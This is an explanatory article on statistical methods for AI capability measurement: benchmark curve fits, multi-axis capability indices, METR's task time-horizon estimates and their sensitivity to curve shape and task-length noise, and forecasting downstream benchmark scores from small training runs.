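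The errors on SWE-bench Verified and GeoBench fit the second pattern. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than predicted, and models like Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower. On GeoBench, Gemini models scored higher than predicted and Claude models scored lower. Ho and colleagues take this as weak evidence that Anthropic optimizes its models more for code and less for multimodal tasks, and that Google DeepMind does the opposite.

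These two benchmarks were chosen because the fit did badly on them, so they don't show how much of the total error comes from specialization. Across benchmarks with more than 25 scores, the average R² is 0.71, well below the reconstructed in-sample figure of 0.93 for all scores pooled. This is partly because the pooled figure also includes variation explained by differences in difficulty between benchmarks.

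Rank correlations give broader evidence because they depend only on the order of the models, which any increasing curve preserves. If one capability fully determined scores, every pair of benchmarks would therefore rank the models identically, apart from ties. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 across 17 benchmarks. It was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for those in different categories.

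The shortfall from 1 therefore comes from noise and from differences in what the benchmarks measure. The gap between 0.79 and 0.68 suggests that broad subject categories explain only part of the shortfall. But some pairs of benchmarks may share as few as five models, so individual correlations can be very imprecise.

Principal component analysis is used to find a few weighted combinations of benchmarks that account for most of the variation in scores. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found one large component and a second of borderline significance. The rest were no larger than random data of the same shape would produce. The second component distinguishes models that are good at agentic tasks but poor at vision and mathematics, a profile common among Claude models.

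Fitting the wrong curve can also create an extra component. Principal component analysis combines scores linearly, but scores on an easy benchmark level off at capabilities where scores on a hard one have barely started to rise. Even if models differed in only one ability, a second component could therefore appear that separated easy benchmarks from hard ones. The extra component that Epoch AI found appears to separate benchmarks by subject, which fits specialization better than a wrong curve.

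A more direct test would keep the estimated capabilities and replace each benchmark's logistic curve with an isotonic regression, which has the lowest in-sample error of any nondecreasing curve. If the error barely dropped, a better link function would improve the fit little. If it dropped a lot, the analyst would need to check held-out scores, because isotonic regression can also fit noise.

### Four axes instead of one

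The four-axis Bayesian index of September 2026 tests the use of a single capability number by giving every model four abilities instead. Each benchmark has a positive weight for each ability. The index adds up the weighted abilities and compares the total with the benchmark's difficulty, then uses a logistic curve with a fixed guessing floor to convert the result into an expected score. Because the abilities are added, strength in one can make up for weakness in another.

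The developers named the four axes fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and legacy question answering. They compared versions by expected log predictive density, estimated by leaving out one score at a time. These are the differences from the final version, counting only scores for which the estimate was reliable in both fits:

| Version | Difference from final version |
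|---|---|
| One axis | −1,000 ± 33 |
| Three axes, with both priors | −191 ± 14 |
| Four axes, without those priors | −107 ± 18 |

The two priors on order are that human experts are at least as good as generalists on every axis, and that new releases in a model family tend to improve on earlier ones. Most of the improvement over using one axis remains without these priors.

By comparison, switching between the logistic curve and the clipped line changes the in-sample log-likelihood on the Rosetta Stone data by 9. The held-out errors correspond to a log-likelihood difference of about 21 in the opposite direction. The comparison is rough because these numbers come from different datasets and error models. But a gain of 1,000 is so much larger that extra dimensions probably matter more for predicting scores than the choice between these two curves.

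The gain may be smaller for a ranking of AI models alone, because the data here include human test-takers, and the one-axis version had to fit benchmarks that are easy for people but hard for AI. In an earlier project, the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab added human groups to the one-axis Rosetta Stone fit. With all the benchmarks included, average people came out more capable than domain experts, because the average people had mostly taken tests that AI models find hard. The project's main analysis left out 8 of the 38 benchmarks to avoid this.

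Missing scores contributed to that result. When the lab filled in estimated scores for tests the groups had not taken, most expert groups moved back ahead of average people. The missing scores would have mattered much less if the tests' order of difficulty were the same for everyone.

The four-axis data contain only about 50 human scores. To account for the whole gain of 1,000, they would have to contribute about 20 each, which would require very large misses. Differences among AI models probably account for much of the gain.

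Similar scores from the same model may also inflate the gain. The index treats each thinking-effort setting as a separate model, so leaving out one setting's score usually leaves scores from nearly identical settings in the data. Leaving out all of a model's settings together might reduce the gain.

The data are also sparse, with only 6% of the possible scores present. The average test-taker has about six scores, barely more than the four abilities to be estimated. Without the priors, repeated runs settled on two different sets of axes. With both priors, all ten runs found the same axes, but four runs placed the human groups and 18 older or smaller models differently on the agentic axis than the other six did. The two solutions fit the scores equally well, but some of their forecasts of when AI will reach human levels differ by months or years. The improvement in prediction is therefore much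 better established than the test-takers' positions on each axis.

Some of the improvement could come from correcting the curve. The eight benchmarks that most clearly define the legacy question-answering axis are old tests last run on models from mid-2024 or earlier, and most already had scores around 90%. The index has guessing floors but no ceilings. If faulty questions were holding scores down on these benchmarks, a separate ability could absorb the errors caused by the missing ceilings, making it look as if the index lacked a dimension.

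Fitting both curves to the same scores and folds, with one axis and with four, would help separate the two kinds of error. Adding fitted ceilings would then show whether the legacy axis is still needed.

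## Success curves on METR's timed tasks

METR's data allow a more direct test of a curve's shape than benchmark averages do, because the horizontal axis is a measured quantity, the time a skilled person needs to complete a task. The suite that METR used for most of 2026 has 228 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, which take a person from a second to more than 20 hours. METR paid professionals to attempt most of the tasks and took the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. For the other 29%, it relied mostly on expert estimates. Each AI model attempts each task about six to eight times, and each attempt counts as a pass or a fail.

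### Reading a time horizon off the curve

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, proposed summarizing a model by its 50% time horizon, the human task length at which it succeeds half the time. To find it, METR fits a logistic curve for each model:

success rate = σ(β(ln h − ln t)) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the task's length, h is the 50% horizon and β is the slope. In the terms used for benchmarks, ln h is the capability and ln t is the difficulty, but the slope varies by model instead of by benchmark.

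The horizon at any other success rate p follows by solving for t. The equation gives (t/h)^β = (1 − p)/p, so

t = h · (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

At p = 0.8 the bracket is 1/4, and the 80% horizon is h · (1/4)^(1/β). Claude Opus 4.6, which had the longest 50% horizon on METR's list in March 2026, has h = 12 hours, and METR's figures imply a slope of about 0.6. (1/4)^(1/0.6) is 0.099, so the 80% horizon is about 1 hour 11 minutes. With a slope of 1 it would be 3 hours.

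The 80% horizon is therefore not a separate measurement. The curve has only two parameters, so it can't fit the top and bottom of the success range independently. METR points out that a model that does better on tasks near its 20% horizon can end up with a lower 80% horizon as a result.

### How failures on easy tasks flatten the curve

METR fits h and β by maximum likelihood, weighting each task by one over the square root of the number of tasks in its family so that large groups of similar tasks don't dominate. Confident predictions that turn out wrong lower the likelihood sharply. Suppose a model fails one of ten attempts at very easy tasks. The ten results lower the log-likelihood by 6.9 if the curve predicted 99.9% success, and by 3.3 if it predicted 90%.

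Shifting a logistic curve left or flattening it lowers its predictions for very short tasks. Shifting it left would worsen the fit on long tasks that the model often completes, so the fitted curve is flatter instead. Flattening also raises the predictions for very long tasks, but this barely worsens the fit because the suite has no tasks longer than 30 hours. For example, Opus 4.6's curve gives it a 22% chance of completing a 100-hour task, which the available data can't test.

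METR showed the effect by editing the data for Opus 4.6 so that the model succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes. The edited results are strictly better than the real ones, yet the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over 2 hours. The slope implied by these figures rose from about 0.6 to nearly 1. The old and new curves cross at a task length of five or six hours, where both predict a success rate of about 60%. The new curve is steeper, so it is higher for shorter tasks and lower for longer ones, and it falls to 50% at a shorter task length.

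The same edit did not substantially lower the 50% horizon of any other model, probably because Opus 4.6 was the closest to the end of the suite. Still, the strongest model's 50% horizon fell when its results improved, which should not happen with a measure of capability.

A modeling mistake had also been flattening the curves. Until March 3, 2026, METR's code maximized ten times the log-likelihood minus β², where the β² term penalized steep slopes. METR concluded that there was no good reason for this penalty. Removing it lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. The change generally raised 80% horizons, with larger effects on some earlier models.

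For weak models the penalty had the opposite effect, making the 50% horizon too short. This is probably because most tasks are too long for a weak model, so the data constrain its curve mainly at success rates below 50%, and flattening the curve around such a point moves the 50% crossing toward shorter tasks. A strong model's curve is constrained mainly above 50%, so its crossing moves toward longer tasks. The penalty therefore exaggerated the gap between old and new models. METR kept the penalty in its code but raised the multiplier on the likelihood from 10 to 100,000, which makes the penalty negligible.

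### The March 2026 comparison

On March 20, 2026, METR published fits of eleven alternatives to the same data.

| What changes | Alternatives |
|---|---|
| Slope | One slope shared by all models |
| Shape of the curve | Logistic with a ceiling of 0.995; Cauchy; Weibull |
| Measure of error | Beta-binomial likelihood (with the same ceiling); least-squares logistic; least-squares Cauchy |
| No fixed shape | Local regression; monotone spline; isotonic regression; rolling average |

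The beta-binomial version gives all attempts at a task a shared success probability, which can differ somewhat from the curve. Local regression (LOESS) fits a short line around each task length, using the nearest half of the data. The rolling average covers all tasks within a factor of two in length. Neither LOESS nor the rolling average requires success to fall as tasks get longer.

To compare the fits, METR left out one model's attempts on one family of similar tasks at a time, refitted the curve without them, and then predicted their outcomes. It did this for every model and each of the roughly 80 families, and scored the predictions by squared error and cross-entropy.

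The logistic curve with a shared slope did best on both measures. METR had first tried pulling each model's slope toward the average, and predictions kept improving as the pull got stronger, so it adopted a single slope. For 20 models, a shared slope reduces the parameters from 40 to 21. The slopes probably differ a little between models, but estimating the differences from this many tasks seems to add more noise than information.

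METR's test gave the shared slope a small advantage, because it could still be estimated partly from other models' attempts at the left-out family. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) removed that advantage by holding out whole families for all 26 models in its data at once, in five folds. The shared slope still beat separate slopes on 11 of 12 measures.

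In METR's test, the ordinary logistic curve, the logistic curve with a ceiling, the Weibull curve and local regression did nearly as well as the model with a shared slope. METR did not list the Cauchy curves, the least-squares fits or the other flexible methods among those that did similarly well. The evidence for sharing a slope is therefore fairly good, but the shape of the tails is still uncertain.

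Across recent models, reasonable alternatives lowered 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised 80% horizons by up to 100%. The next table gives horizons for Opus 4.6 on four of the curves. The 50% and 80% horizons are calculated from percentages that METR published, and the 99% horizons come from extending each curve.

| Curve | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, own slope | 12.0 hours | 1 h 10 min | 19 seconds |
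| Logistic with 0.995 ceiling | 11.2 hours | 1 h 17 min | 11 seconds |
| Logistic, shared slope | 8.4 hours | 1 h 36 min | 2 minutes |
| Weibull | 11.2 hours | 1 h 8 min | 8 seconds |

In each of the first two columns, the largest value is 1.4 times the smallest, but in the last column it is about 16 times the smallest. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons. It estimates that measuring them would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. If 2% of the tasks were faulty, no model could reach 99% success, and every model's 99% horizon would be zero.

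If all models share a slope, the 80% horizon is the same fraction of the 50% horizon for every model, here about a fifth, so the two horizons must grow at the same rate. When each model has its own slope, the growth rates can differ, so METR's finding that both horizons follow similar trends is some evidence that slopes haven't changed much over time.

### Uncertainty from the tasks themselves

METR considers the choice of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than the choice of curve. It computes its confidence intervals by refitting each model's curve to thousands of random resamples of the task families, the tasks within them and the attempts. These intervals have often extended a factor of two in each direction. Lee (2026) noted in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. All four 50% horizons in the table are well within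 that range.

A small set of tasks can change the estimate as much as a different curve can. When METR removed the 34 publicly available tasks, Opus 4.6's 50% horizon fell by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes, while most other models' horizons changed by only 5% to 10%. Most of Opus 4.6's drop came from the suite's five tasks from RE-Bench, a benchmark of machine-learning research. On four of those five, success rates rose from between 0% and 50% for Opus 4.5 to between 86% and 100% for Opus 4.6. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks.

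The intervals don't include uncertainty about the curve's shape, because METR fits a logistic curve to every resample. More tasks of the same lengths would narrow the intervals but wouldn't correct a wrong shape. Longer tasks would help with both. In January 2026, METR raised the number of tasks estimated to take eight hours or more from 14 to 31. In May, it added a notice that horizons above 16 hours on its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, are unreliable.

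The task lengths are noisy too. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. Mislabeled lengths mix easy tasks in with hard ones, which flattens the fitted curve. The longest task lengths are also likely to be too high, because a task is more likely to rank among the longest if its length was overestimated.

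METR tried to correct for this by adding extra noise to the task lengths, measuring how much the horizons moved, and extrapolating back to zero noise. This lowered Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by 36% when the curve used the model's own slope, but by only 6% when it used the shared slope. After the correction, the four curves in the table put the horizon between 6 hours 49 minutes and 7 hours 51 minutes. Much of the difference between their estimates of the 50% horizon may therefore come from noisy lengths, which affect some curves more than others. The correction is very uncertain, and METR couldn't rule out a reduction of anywhere from 0% to 60%.

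Other corrections to the task lengths go the opposite way. METR ignores the time people spent on failed attempts, which makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that counting failed attempts raises horizons by 28% to 47%. Including the uncertainty in human times widened the confidence intervals by 14%.

### Constant hazard and the Weibull curve

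The logistic curve has no account of why longer tasks are harder. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple one: an agent has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in each minute of a task, counted in human working time. Statisticians call the rate of failure among those still going the hazard, and here it is constant. Success then decays like a radioactive substance, with the 50% horizon as its half-life:

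success rate = 2^(−t/h)

A constant-hazard curve has only one parameter, so the 50% horizon determines every other horizon. The 80% horizon is ln(0.8)/ln(0.5) = 0.32 times as long. With a half-life of 12 hours, Opus 4.6 would have an 80% horizon of 3 hours 52 minutes, more than three times METR's figure. The constant-hazard curve also predicts even fewer failures on easy tasks than METR's logistic curve, with a success rate of 98.6% on 15-minute tasks compared with 91%.

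Gus Hamilton fitted METR's data with the Weibull survival curve, exp(−(t/λ)^κ), which has a constant hazard when κ = 1. Its 80% horizon is 0.32^(1/κ) times its 50% horizon. METR's Weibull fit for Opus 4.6 gives an 80% horizon of 1 hour 8 minutes and a 50% horizon of 11.2 hours, which implies κ of about 0.5. When κ = 0.5, the hazard is proportional to 1/√t, so it is half as high four hours into a task as after one hour.

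The hazard can fall for a group of tasks even if it is constant on every task, so a falling hazard doesn't show that agents become more reliable once they have made a good start. If half of the tasks have a half-life of 1 hour and the other half 100 hours, 25% of attempts fail in the first hour. Only 6% of the remaining attempts fail in the fourth hour, because most attempts at the harder tasks have already failed.

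METR's repeated attempts suggest that such mixing matters. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Six independent attempts, each with a 50% chance of success, would all agree on only 3% of tasks, not two-thirds. METR's beta-binomial version raises that to only about 9%, so its allowance for related attempts looks much too small. Across all models, Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of the sets of repeated attempts were unanimous, compared with about 60% expected from a logistic curve with independent attempts. The curves mostly describe which tasks a model can do, and much less its chance of making a mistake partway through a task.

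Ududec, in *Toy Models for Task-Horizon Scaling*, a talk on METR's data, adds task differences to the hazard account. Ududec divides a task into steps that must all go well enough, so the success rate is the product of the steps' probabilities, each conditional on the earlier steps having gone well. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

success rate = exp(−Σ s_i), where s_i = −ln(probability of step i)

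If the sum grows as a power of task length, the result is a Weibull curve. Ududec fits the logarithm of the sum with one term for the model, one for length and one for the task. In METR's fit, groups of models tend to deviate from their predicted success rates on the same tasks. This pattern disappeared in Ududec's fit, perhaps more because of the task term than the Weibull shape, since METR's curve cannot represent a task that is unusually hard for its length. A similar pattern among groups of tasks remained, and Ududec suspects that something in the equation is still wrong.

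### Refits that separate length from difficulty

Nguyen and Fithian kept the logistic curve but replaced the logarithm of task length with a monotone spline of that logarithm, shared by all the models, so that difficulty could rise faster over some lengths than others. A second version also gave each task its own difficulty. Both versions predicted held-out families better on average than the straight-line version with a shared slope, on all 12 measures. METR's monotone spline had not done as well, probably because each model had its own spline.

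The shared spline is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so tasks of those lengths are about equally hard for AI. Most of the improvement came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some of these models' horizon estimates moved outside METR's confidence intervals. For the strongest models, the new curves nearly coincide with the old ones, so the spline does little to settle how long Opus 4.6's horizon is.

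Giving each task its own difficulty allows two definitions of the 80% horizon. The "typical" horizon is the length at which a task of average difficulty for its length has an 80% chance of success. The "marginal" horizon is the length at which a randomly chosen task has an 80% chance of success. For example, suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 12 hours and a slope of 1.5, and half of the tasks at each length are as hard as typical tasks five times longer, while the other half are as easy as typical tasks five times shorter. Its typical 80% horizon is 4.8 hours, but its marginal 80% horizon is only 1.8 hours. Both definitions give the same 50% horizon because the easy and hard tasks balance.

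Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, estimated both the typical and the marginal horizon from METR's data. For the strongest model in the original analysis, the typical 80% horizon was around 110 minutes and the marginal one around 5 minutes, compared with METR's figure of 42 minutes. Moss at first treated METR's figure as a typical horizon and concluded that it was about ten times too optimistic. METR's Thomas Kwa replied that the figure is closer to a marginal horizon, because a curve fitted to all tasks of a given length already averages over easy and hard ones. Moss accepted that it was not the typical horizon but doubted that it was the marginal one.

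The statistician Alexander Barry had built a similar model, and its marginal 80% horizons for recent AI models were about twice METR's. Barry suspected Moss's horizons were so short because the analysis pooled estimated task lengths with measured ones, so errors in the estimates looked like real differences in difficulty. If so, how an analysis handles noisy task lengths can change an 80% horizon far more than any of the curves in METR's comparison did.

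METR revised its measurements again on November 20, 2026, when Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Longer tasks should help to estimate the right-hand end of the strongest models' curves. But Nguyen and Fithian had warned a month earlier that difficulty may not keep rising at the same rate for tasks longer than the 30 hours covered until then, and that a straight-line fit would not show the change.

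## Predicting a large model's score from smaller training runs

METR fits its curves to models that already exist. Developers also want to predict a model's score before they pay to train it. To do this, they train a series of much smaller models by the same recipe, fit a curve to the results and extend it to the planned size. Researchers call this predictable scaling. The horizontal axis is a known quantity, usually training compute, and the shared recipe avoids many of the problems of comparing different developers' models. The main difficulty is that the curve must extend far beyond the data, since the large run may use a hundred or a thousand times as much compute as the small ones.

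OpenAI gave an early example in its 2023 report on GPT-4. As Krajewski and colleagues recount, OpenAI fitted a power law to smaller runs, with up to a thousand times less compute, and used it to predict results on HumanEval, a set of programming problems:

−(average of ln(pass rate)) = A·X^(−k)

X is training compute, and A and k are fitted. Averaging logarithms gives extra weight to problems the model rarely solves. For example, if a model solves two problems at rates of 90% and 10%, its average pass rate is 50%, and −ln(0.5) is 0.69, but the average of −ln(0.9) and −ln(0.1) is 1.20. OpenAI noted that some individual problems did not improve steadily even though the average did.

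Meta's 2024 report on Llama 3 predicted accuracy on multiple-choice benchmarks in two steps, first predicting loss from compute and then accuracy from loss. *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (2024) applied the same idea to OLMo, a family of open models, using a "ladder" of small models trained for the purpose.

### Two steps by way of the loss

The loss measures how badly a model predicts text. It is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. It falls smoothly as training compute grows, so the first step is a power law with a constant:

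ℓ = E + A·X^(−k)

E is the part of the loss that no amount of compute removes. If the small models differ in how much data they get per parameter, compute alone doesn't determine the loss, and the analyst uses model size N and the number of training tokens T instead:

ℓ = E + A/N^a + B/T^b

The second step is a logistic curve with a floor and a ceiling:

score = F + (U − F) / (1 + e^(s(ℓ − ℓ₀)))

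F and U are the floor and ceiling, as before, s is the steepness, and ℓ₀ is the loss at the midpoint between them.

These formulas often use a loss other than the general training loss. Llama 3 and the OLMo ladder both used the loss on the correct answers to the benchmark's questions. The exact choice may not matter much. Krajewski and colleagues fitted logistic curves to predict accuracy from each of several such measures, and all the fits had an R² above 0.95.

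Each data point for the first step requires a full training run, but the second step can use many checkpoints (saved copies of a model partway through training) from a single run. The data for the second step can even come from other models. Van Adrichem and colleagues report that, for one ladder whose small models all scored at chance, a researcher borrowed the loss-to-accuracy curve from outside models.

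The OLMo ladder's targets were a model with 7 billion parameters trained on 4 trillion tokens and one with 13 billion parameters trained on 5 trillion tokens. Training the ladder took 1% of the compute used for the targets. Forecasts were less accurate for tasks whose scores fluctuated more from one checkpoint to the next.

### How a small error in the loss grows

Suppose three small models, trained with 10^19, 10^20 and 10^21 floating-point operations (FLOP, the usual unit of training compute), have losses of 1.60, 1.40 and 1.24. The first tenfold increase in compute cut the loss by 0.20 and the second by 0.16, 80% as much. A power law with a constant keeps each cut at 80% of the one before, so the next two tenfold increases cut the loss by 0.128 and 0.102, giving a predicted loss of 1.010 at 10^23 FLOP.

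Suppose random variation had made the third loss 1.25 instead of 1.24. The cuts would be 0.20 and 0.15, a ratio of 75%, and the same formula would predict 1.053. An error of 0.01 in one small run would therefore change the prediction for the target model by 0.043.

How this affects the predicted score depends on where the target falls on the second curve. The table shows three invented four-option benchmarks with a floor of 25%, a ceiling of 100% and a steepness of 10.

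| Benchmark | Midpoint ℓ₀ | Score at a loss of 1.010 | Score at a loss of 1.053 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1.4 | 98.5% | 97.7% | 0.8 points |
| Medium | 1.0 | 60.7% | 52.8% | 7.9 points |
| Hard | 0.6 | 26.2% | 25.8% | 0.4 points |

On the steep part of the curve, an error of 0.01 in the loss forecast changes the predicted score by almost 2 percentage points. On the flat parts, the same error barely changes the predicted score, so a forecast that a model will stay near chance on a hard benchmark can be accurate even if the loss forecast was poor.

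The second step adds its own error. On the medium benchmark, the three small models would score 25.2%, 26.3% and 31.2%, so the analyst has to infer the whole rise from its first few points. With 1,000 questions, the standard error of the third score is about 1.5 points. If that model scored one standard error higher, at 32.7%, a curve through the last two scores with the same floor and ceiling would predict 71% for the large model instead of 61%, even with a perfect loss forecast.

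### From compute straight to accuracy

Krajewski and colleagues, at Apple, skip the loss. They fit the Gompertz curve described earlier, in which the logarithm of accuracy follows a power law in compute:

−ln(score) = A·X^(−k)

If a score rises from 50% to 60% with ten times the compute, −ln(score) falls by 26%, from 0.693 to 0.511. Under a power law, another tenfold increase cuts it by 26% again, to 0.376, which is a score of 69%. OpenAI's formula for GPT-4 is the same, except that it averages the logarithms of the scores on individual problems instead of taking the logarithm of the average score.

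The study covers 130 training runs, with models of up to 17 billion parameters trained on up to 350 billion tokens of web text, code and mathematics. For the main test, the researchers used 20 tokens per parameter. They fitted each curve to runs of up to 6×10^21 FLOP and predicted the scores of runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The table gives averages over twelve benchmarks, in percentage points.

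| Method | Typical error on the runs used for fitting | Average error on larger runs |
|---|---|---|
| Direct power law | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| Broken power law with one break | 0.7 | 2.0 |
| Two steps, straight line from loss to accuracy | 2.3 | 4.4 |
| Two steps, logistic from loss to accuracy | 1.7 | 4.7 |

The direct power law predicted best, although the broken power law, with six parameters instead of two, fitted the smaller runs more closely. But the direct law's lead is not robust. In the paper's benchmark-by-benchmark results, where the average errors are somewhat higher (2.0 and 2.5 points), each law predicted better on six of the twelve benchmarks. The direct law was off by 5.6 points on GSM8K and by 0.5 on SciQ, a set of science questions.

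The advantage over the two-step methods is much larger. Krajewski and colleagues attribute it to compounding errors, as in the example above, and say that the two-step curves often fitted the smaller runs better but extrapolated worse. That happened on ARC-Challenge, where the two-step logistic fitted better than the broken power law. On average, though, the two-step curves also fitted the smaller runs worse, so they may have extrapolated worse partly because they described these benchmarks poorly.

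Apple's 6.7-fold extrapolation is also short. By the standard estimate of six operations per parameter per token, the larger OLMo target used about ten times the compute of Apple's largest run, and both OLMo forecasts spanned at least a factor of 30. Apple's comparison doesn't show which method would do better over a range that wide.

For models with other ratios of tokens to parameters, the researchers replaced the right-hand side with A/N^a + B/T^b, the two-variable loss formula without its constant. The average error was 1.8 points on held-out runs, which included the largest models and all those trained on 160 tokens per parameter. Another version, for coding problems, predicts the chance of at least one success in several attempts, with an average error of 2.8 points.

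All of these results depend on leaving out the weakest models. In the main test, the researchers fitted only runs that scored at least 5 points above chance, because scores closer to chance were too noisy. They also found that extrapolation is reliable only above a minimum amount of compute for each benchmark. When they repeated the study with models trained on C4, a collection of web pages, the law still held on general questions, but coding and mathematics scores stayed at chance.

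### Why accuracy is harder to predict than loss

Part of the explanation lies in how multiple-choice questions are scored. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, followed the calculation from loss to accuracy one step at a time:

1. Take the log-probability that the model gives to the correct answer, out of all the text it could produce.
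2. Convert it to an ordinary probability.
3. Divide by the total probability of the listed answers.
4. Score 1 if the correct answer has the highest probability on the list, and 0 otherwise.

One study measured how closely each question's result tracked training compute at each step in converting a model's output probabilities to accuracy, using five model families and twelve benchmarks. On ARC-Challenge, about 90% of the questions had a correlation above 0.75 at the first step. Only 40% did after the third step, and the share was even lower for accuracy. The other benchmarks showed a similar pattern.

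The score becomes harder to predict at the third step, where the probabilities of the wrong answers enter the calculation. Suppose a model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.4 on a four-option question. The model is right if the other three answers get 0.2 each but wrong if one of them gets 0.6, even though the loss on the correct answer is the same in both cases.

For a given probability of the correct answer, the probabilities of the wrong ones can vary by several orders of magnitude. This variation doesn't average out over many questions, because a wrong answer lowers accuracy only when it becomes more probable than the correct one. Wrong answers also tend to become more probable as compute increases, presumably because better models favor plausible answers generally. Replacing accuracy with the Brier score, a continuous measure based on squared errors in the probabilities, didn't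 restore the correlation, since it also depends on the wrong answers. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest fitting a separate trend to every wrong answer, but they leave open whether anyone can extrapolate such trends accurately.

If every small model scores near zero on a benchmark without answer options, many different curves fit the scores equally well. Noise can hide a real trend. On a test of 1,000 four-option questions, the scores of models that only guess have a standard deviation of 1.4 points, so a true gain of one point is hard to detect. Scores also vary by chance between training runs of the same recipe.

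The trend can also change direction. On some tasks larger models do worse, and on others scores fall and then recover as model size increases. A curve that always rises can't fit these patterns, and results from small models are little help in predicting a reversal that happens only at larger sizes.

### The case that most trends are irregular

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reexamined 46 tasks from an earlier study to see how often accuracy followed a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. It did on 18 tasks (39%). They sorted the other 28 into five groups: tasks on which larger models did worse, tasks on which the trend reversed, noisy tasks, tasks with no visible trend, and "breakthrough" tasks, on which scores stayed flat and then climbed.

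The criterion behind the 39% figure is narrower than whether anyone can predict a task's score, though the figure is sometimes read that way. Breakthrough tasks count as failures even when their scores follow an S-shaped curve, which is the shape that the second step of the two-step method fits. Lourie and colleagues exclude them because a sigmoid is hard to extrapolate from its flat part. That objection is fair when all the small models score at chance, but weaker when some have already begun to improve.

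They also found that conclusions depend on the text used to measure the loss. When they measured it on C4, models trained on the RedPajama dataset appeared to improve faster on CoQA, a question-answering task, than models trained on C4. When they measured it on code, the order reversed. Two studies that shared ten tasks showed different-looking trends on three of them. On CommonsenseQA, the trend was erratic in one study and smooth in the other, though the first study used fewer answer options. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, one study showed no trend because its models covered too narrow a range of losses.

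*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites evidence that models with the same loss have similar capabilities as long as their training data is the same, even if they differ in size, architecture or tokenizer. This partly answers the point about data, because the reversals on CoQA came from comparing models trained on different data, which a developer forecasting a single recipe doesn't need to do. But it doesn't account for the 39% result, because irregular trends were common even with the training data held fixed.

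Another remedy is to replace the single loss with a weighted sum of losses on different texts. Li, Gu and Zhang (2026) do this in *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization*, keeping the logistic second step and fitting the weights for each benchmark. Errors were low on all 14 benchmarks they tried, but an accurate fit took more than 200 sets of text, so the method needs many checkpoints.

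Krajewski and colleagues reply that accuracy is predictable when the data mixture is fixed and models have enough compute to score clearly above chance. Their results are compatible with the 39% figure. They studied twelve popular benchmarks with one carefully tuned recipe and dropped the runs near chance, while the 46 tasks included many on which small models had barely started to improve. Lourie and colleagues limit their claim to current practice and expect that better methods may overcome the difficulties. Until then, they advise checking each task for a regular trend before relying on one.

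### Hints for models that score near zero

The direct method has nothing to fit when every small model is at chance. Van Adrichem and colleagues (2026), at Stanford, get around this by making the benchmark easier. They tried three kinds of hint:

- Truncation: the prompt includes the first part of a worked solution.
- Masking: the prompt includes the whole solution with some of its words hidden.
- Logit mixing: a stronger "teacher" model that has seen the solution influences each token the small model writes.

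With no hint, the benchmark is the original one. Scores rise smoothly with the hint level H, even for models that fail almost every problem without help. The researchers fit the floored sigmoid law introduced earlier to the scores at all hint levels at once. Above the floor, the score depends on β₁S + β₂H + β₃, where S is the logarithm of compute.

This makes hints interchangeable with compute. Suppose β₁ is 2 for each tenfold increase in compute and β₂ is 6. A hint level of 0.5 then adds 3 to the sum, as much as 1.5 tenfold increases in compute. With that hint, a model trained with 10^20 FLOP should score the same as a model trained with about 3×10^21 FLOP and no hint. Small models with hints therefore provide data on the part of the curve that only large models reach without hints. To forecast a large model's score, the analyst sets H to zero and S to the planned compute.

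The main test used Delphi, an open series of models trained with between 3×10^18 and 10^23 FLOP. Without hints, every Delphi model below 10^22 FLOP scores between 0.5% and 2% on GSM8K. With half the words of the solution visible, all of these models trained with at least 9×10^18 FLOP score above 7%. The table compares forecasts from the hinted law with those from a plain logistic curve fitted to the same models' unhinted scores.

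| Forecast | Error of the plain logistic | Error of the hinted law |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi on GSM8K, fitted up to 10^20 FLOP | 13 points | Under 3 points |
| Qwen2.5 on AIME competition problems, fitted to the two smallest models | 88.2 points | 3.0 points |
| Median over all families and benchmarks reported | 21 points | 4.3 points |

The Delphi forecast is impressive, since it spans a factor of 1,000 in compute and the large model actually scored 25.9%. Extra data without hints barely helped the plain logistic, which still predicted a score 12 points too low when fitted to models of up to 10^22 FLOP.

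Some of the improvement comes from comparison with a weak baseline. A logistic curve through two scores near zero can have almost any slope, and on Qwen2.5 it predicted nearly 100% for a model that scored 12%. The main results also leave out families in which every model scored zero or every model scored above zero, so they concentrate on cases where hints should help most. On Delphi, truncation and masking each made substantial errors when extrapolating far. Their average did well because one forecast was too high and the other too low, and the errors may not cancel on another model ladder.

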